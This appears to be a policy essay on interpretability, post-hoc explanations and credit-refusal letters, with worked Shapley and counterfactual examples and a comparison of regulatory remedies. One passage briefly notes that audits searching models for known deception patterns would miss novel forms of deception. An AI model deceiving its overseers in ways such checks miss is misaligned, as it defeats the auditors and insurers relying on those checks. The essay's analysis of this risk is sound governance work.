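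Redacted evidence is a particular problem for interpretability, where a finding often depends on how somebody labelled an internal feature or which graph they judged satisfying. Outside researchers usually cannot repeat the experiment because the strongest models are private. If the company also redacts the evidence, a policymaker has to trust the evaluator's summary of the company's interpretation.

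External review can still improve a safety argument by giving the company a specific objection to address. METR (2026) concluded in May that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and published an updated review in anticipation of changes Anthropic planned to make.

### Two papers on interpretability for governance

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can help people who govern AI. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by whether somebody can act on it. The field does not yet fully meet that standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

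They suggest tests for findings meant to identify part of a mechanism, and these tests would also suit a safety report. Changing the component should change the behaviour as the explanation predicts and leave unrelated behaviour the same. The finding should hold in more than one setting, and researchers should compare the method with simpler alternatives that need no knowledge of the network's internals. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, for example, a careful reader would ask whether suppressing unrelated activity to the same degree also made the model misbehave. If it did, the researchers might only have damaged the model.

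Orgad and colleagues also hold that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment depends on the model's goals. They consider verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms largely unsolved, and the two views together imply that nobody can fully establish alignment today. They don't draw this conclusion, but regulators should, because a company's safety report can at best show that misalignment is unlikely.

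*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), written at the company Lexsi Labs, makes a more ambitious case. It argues that AI audits, certification and insurance need "verifiable causal evidence" about how models behave, and that mechanistic interpretability provides the basis for it. The paper proposes designing models for inspection from the start, with permanent records linking each decision to the parts of the network that produced it. An auditor could trace a decision, a certifier could repeat standard experiments on each new version, and an insurer could look for known patterns of deception before setting a price.

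The proposal is attractive because a model built from separate, sparsely connected parts might be much easier to examine than one that engineers have to take apart afterwards, and a buyer could require this design in a contract. Sengupta and colleagues also caution that mechanistic methods don't yet scale to the most advanced models, that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and that "explanation theater", a compelling story that collapses under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

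Those concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability provides verifiable evidence. If two accounts of a lending model fit its behaviour equally well, and only one involves the applicant's race, an auditor who found the other could certify the model in good faith. In the paper's example, such a design "could" allow a regulator to confirm that a model's rules comply with anti-discrimination law, but the abstract omits the "could".

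A table in the same paper even rates mechanistic interpretability as more scalable than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers routinely use that technique on their largest models, whereas mechanistic work "doesn't scale to frontier models", according to the paper's own introduction. An official who copied the table into a briefing would wrongly imply that mechanistic interpretability is the more scalable of the two in practice.

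Sengupta and colleagues also write that the AI Act requires transparency for high-risk applications, "particularly" for general-purpose AI. The Act treats these as separate categories and sets out their duties in different chapters. It does not require a company selling a credit-scoring model or one selling a general language model to trace decisions through circuits.

The insurance example is probably the most practical of their suggestions, because an insurer can charge more when the evidence is poor instead of requiring proof. But a search for known patterns of deception helps an insurer price only those kinds of deception, and the losses most likely to ruin the insurer would come from a kind nobody had seen before.

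## What happens when a rule relies on an unfaithful explanation

US law requires a bank to state its actual principal reasons for refusing credit but lets it choose the method for identifying them, and different methods often give different results. While an insurer that doubts a company's evidence can charge the company more, the applicant with $4,000 in her account can only read her refusal letter and decide how to respond.

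### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the bank's model adds up risk points and refuses anyone who reaches 40. It gives 40 points for being divorced, 15 for a balance below $14,000 and 10 for a new job. All three apply to the applicant, so she scores 65. Among all applicants, 20% are divorced, 50% have a low balance and 30% have a new job. Low balances and new jobs are as common among divorced applicants as among the rest.

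For a model this simple, the Shapley value of each problem is its points multiplied by the share of the comparison group that doesn't have it. The bank has to decide whom to compare her with, and whether to explain her score or the decision (1 for a refusal, 0 for an approval).

| What the bank explains | Comparison group | Divorce | Low balance | New job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her score | All applicants | 32 | 7.5 | 7 |
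| Her score | Divorced applicants | 0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| The refusal | All applicants | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the table is an exact Shapley value. An analyst might choose the divorced group for an innocent reason, such as comparing the applicant with similar people, and the letter would then cite her balance and her new job. She spends two years saving $10,000, stays in the job and reapplies. She now has 40 points, and the bank refuses her again. If her file had said "married", she would have had 25 points and got the loan the first time.

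The bank has broken the law twice. It is not allowed to count her marital status against her or, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, to leave a principal reason out of the letter. But she has no cause to suspect either violation, so she probably won't complain.

The bank may not know either, because its compliance staff see sensible reasons in the letters. Meanwhile, the model keeps rejecting applicants who would have repaid, and each refusal adds to the bank's legal liability. Shanklin and colleagues quote the legislative history of the US rule, which was written on the assumption that creditors who must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. That deterrent is much weaker if software can supply an innocuous reason for any refusal.

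A supervisor who reads a thousand of these letters will see balances and jobs mentioned, but not marital status. Complaints won't help much, since applicants mostly complain about what they can see. The letters might even do harm if the supervisor concludes from them that the model doesn't need testing.

### The argument that post-hoc explanations cannot do this job

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this problem has no technical fix. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

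1. Legislators want explanations so that people can trust decisions, contest them or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves these purposes.
2. When a bank refuses a loan, its interests oppose the applicant's. An explanation that exposed a fault would help her challenge the bank, so the bank has no incentive to provide one.
3. A complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision. It has many possible summaries, each of which depends on somebody's choices.
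4. The bank makes those choices. It picks the explanation method, the settings, the model itself and, for methods such as SHAP, the comparison data.
5. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and nobody can prove that another plausible one is more correct.
6. An examiner who wanted to check the explanations would need permission to run the model. With that permission, she would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly.

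The argument applies only when the parties have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues see good uses for the same methods in debugging and scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

They support it with simulations on small public datasets. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual. They also trained two credit models of similar accuracy (76% and 74%). For a typical individual on whom both models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. In another test, they trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and a second on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart.

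Several of these premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. One assumption is that the bank and the applicant have opposed interests. This fits a bank that fears a discrimination claim, but banks also make money by lending to people who repay, so a bank has some reason to tell a promising applicant what would get her approved. The simulations show that a bank would have many explanations to choose from, but they don't measure how often real lenders pick the one that suits them.

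Some variation between models' explanations is harmless. In one simulation, two diabetes models agreed on 94% of their predictions but had different SHAP explanations. If the models used different inputs, their explanations *should* differ. A bank can still exploit its freedom to choose a model, but the explanation may be faithful to the model it chose.

The premise that no single correct explanation exists is mostly conceptual, and it seems to be the weakest part of the argument. The table shows that there is no unique answer to how much her divorce contributed to her score, but whether the bank would have approved her if she had been married does have a definite answer. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that different methods measure different things, and reply that this is their point, since the bank can choose among them. That is a good reply while the rules are vague, but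 a rule that specified the question would remove much of that choice.

The last step is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less so for an applicant who can't run the model and wants to know about her own case. Bordt and colleagues also say that researchers don't yet know which legal questions an examiner could answer just by running a model.

### Whether people notice

An unfaithful explanation would do less damage if people could recognise it. Most experiments have instead tested whether explanations help people judge when an AI system's answer is wrong.

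*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 participants a language model's answers with explanations in different styles. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People can also trust AI too little. The paper cites a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

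In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. For people with experience of AI, text explanations worked best. When the suggestion differed from their own choice, they switched 51.1% of the time if the AI was right and 36.9% if it was wrong, so they could evidently tell the difference to some extent but still accepted many wrong suggestions.

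The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made participants more accurate on a reasoning task called RAVEN, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. On a different task, participants who saw explanations were the most likely both to accept correct predictions and to override incorrect ones.

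*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites a fraud-detection study in which LIME, SHAP and a similar tool substantially lowered analysts' accuracy, but it omits part of the result. According to the abstract of that study (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), analysts did worse with explanations than with the transaction data alone, but better than when they saw the model's score without an explanation. A bank that has already decided to show its staff the score would conclude from the full result that adding explanations helps.

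*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises the experiment closest to the case of a false refusal letter. When the AI's decision was correct but its explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the decision. An applicant who knows her balance is low would find it easy to do the same. The experiment also found that causal explanations helped participants recognise when the AI was wrong, so explanations don't always make people too trusting.

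Loan officers are in much the same position as these participants, and expertise may not protect them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper suggests making users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept a recommendation.

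### How much of the harm anyone has observed

Most of the harm described so far is argued or simulated. Bordt and colleagues use public datasets, Shanklin and colleagues use an invented example of a letter that hides a wrong entry, and Chung and colleagues do not trace any injury to a particular false explanation.

CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet Austria comes closer. The company's information made her look creditworthy, but its assessment had kept her from getting a phone contract. However, the judges were deciding how much the company had to tell her, and they did not find that its explanation was false.

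A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare, because false explanations are hard to catch. An applicant who receives a plausible reason has no cause to complain, and outsiders can't compare the explanation with the model unless somebody gives them access. For the same reason, critics have no good basis for saying the harm is common.

### What a true counterfactual can do

Wachter and colleagues would say that the applicant doesn't need an explanation of how the model works. She may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and a true counterfactual helps with all three.

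This is the best reply to Bordt and colleagues, because a counterfactual is true or false even if it is one of a hundred possible ones. If the bank writes that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan, anyone with access to the model can change the balance, find that she still has 50 points and show that the statement is false. They don't need to settle how much each factor contributed.

A true counterfactual is often enough to find mistakes in a file. If a bank tells an applicant who earns £48,000 that an income of £45,000 would have changed the result, she knows immediately that something is wrong. Wachter and colleagues point out that without the counterfactual, she might have to check tens of thousands of items without knowing which ones mattered.

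The explanation is enough for planning a new application only if the bank's model stays the same. Wachter and colleagues suggest freezing the model for that applicant, or having the bank promise the loan by contract if she meets the stated terms within a set time. The promise is attractive because the bank would bear the cost of a false explanation. It would also protect her from side effects, such as losing points because the better-paid job she took is new.

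A counterfactual is much less useful for detecting discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. For five students, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would give an average prediction. The counterfactuals for both Black students included changing their race to white, while those for the three white students changed only test scores. A regulator who saw only the white students' explanations would have found no sign that the model used race.

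A lender could exploit this. Suppose the bank's model also takes off 30 points for an income above $80,000. With that income, the divorced applicant would have had 35 points, so the bank could truthfully write to her that earning more would have got her the loan, without mentioning the divorce. The letter would not satisfy the US duty to disclose the principal reasons, and would be useless to an auditor. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias.

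### What the remedies would cost and catch

| Remedy | Main cost | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require readable models | Rebuilding the model, and any loss of accuracy | An openly unlawful factor | Data that stand in for that factor |
| Put a faithfulness test in the rule | Agreeing on the test | Advice that would not have worked | A true reason that hides a worse one |
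| Test outcomes and give auditors access | Skilled staff, data and access to the model | Unequal treatment of similar applicants | A mistake in one person's file |
| Drop the duty where no method can meet it | Applicants lose their reasons | Nothing | Everything above |

*Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and says policymakers should set "no-go" zones for them, depending on the use and its impact. It also suggests considering compulsory audits and certification for high-impact uses.

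Their example of a readable rule is to lend if an applicant's salary in thousands of dollars minus her age is more than 20. A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 scores 18, so the lender refuses her. She can work out that she needed more than $52,000, that a 29-year-old with the same salary would have got the loan, and that at 34 she will need more than $54,000. She can also see that her age counted against her, which may be grounds for a complaint because US law restricts how lenders use age.

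All three authors work for PolyML, a Canadian AI company, and their paper promotes a technique called Fiins, which selects a few highly predictive features before anyone builds the model. They say that the resulting model is fully interpretable whatever algorithm it uses. That claim is too strong, because knowing that a neural network uses salary, age and balance doesn't tell anyone how it combines them. The paper's own comparison of methods lists "n/a" for whether Fiins explains the entire process.

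Readable models also don't guarantee fair results. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which using mostly features that people considered fair made algorithms slightly more racist and less accurate. Bordt and colleagues know of no research on readable models used by someone who wants to mislead.

A regulator could require that the applicant would have been approved if every factor named in the letter were corrected. The letter about her balance and new job fails this test, because she would still have 40 points. The test takes only one run of the model, but the letter about earning $80,000 passes it. It would also fail some honest letters. If an applicant has six serious problems and the bank names the worst four, correcting those four may not be enough. A different test would make different mistakes, so the regulator has to decide which ones matter most.

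Bordt and colleagues favour outcome testing for finding discrimination. An examiner could take a thousand refused applications from divorced people, change "divorced" to "married" and run them again. The bank's model would then approve all thousand, whatever the letters had said. To catch a model that infers divorce from other data, the examiner would also have to compare approval rates for married and divorced people with similar finances.

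Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with the source code and training data would need considerable staff and resources for this work. Evidence of unequal results has also become less useful under American law. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even without intent to discriminate. The ban on treating an individual worse because of her marital status remains, so the test that changes one entry can still provide evidence of a violation.

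**Dropping the duty** would at least end the false reassurance and save lenders money. But applicants would lose a way to find errors, and exempting models that nobody can explain would reward banks for choosing them. Replacing the duty with outcome testing makes more sense than simply removing it.

Chung and colleagues fear that explanation rules will become a "box-ticking" exercise, with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards. They looked at one start-up, Arthur, whose documentation repeatedly mentioned explainability without giving details. The software reference showed that Arthur's product used LIME. A bank could easily buy such a product, record that its model was explainable and never learn about the method's limits.

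They think US credit law sets a clearer standard because it rules out systems that can't isolate the main factors in a decision. But the letter about the balance and the new job clearly isolates two factors, and correcting both would not have got her the loan. A faithfulness test could become a formality if the bank chooses the test and judges its own results. A contractual promise to lend on the stated terms is harder to fake, because the bank has to give the applicant the loan when she comes back with $14,000.
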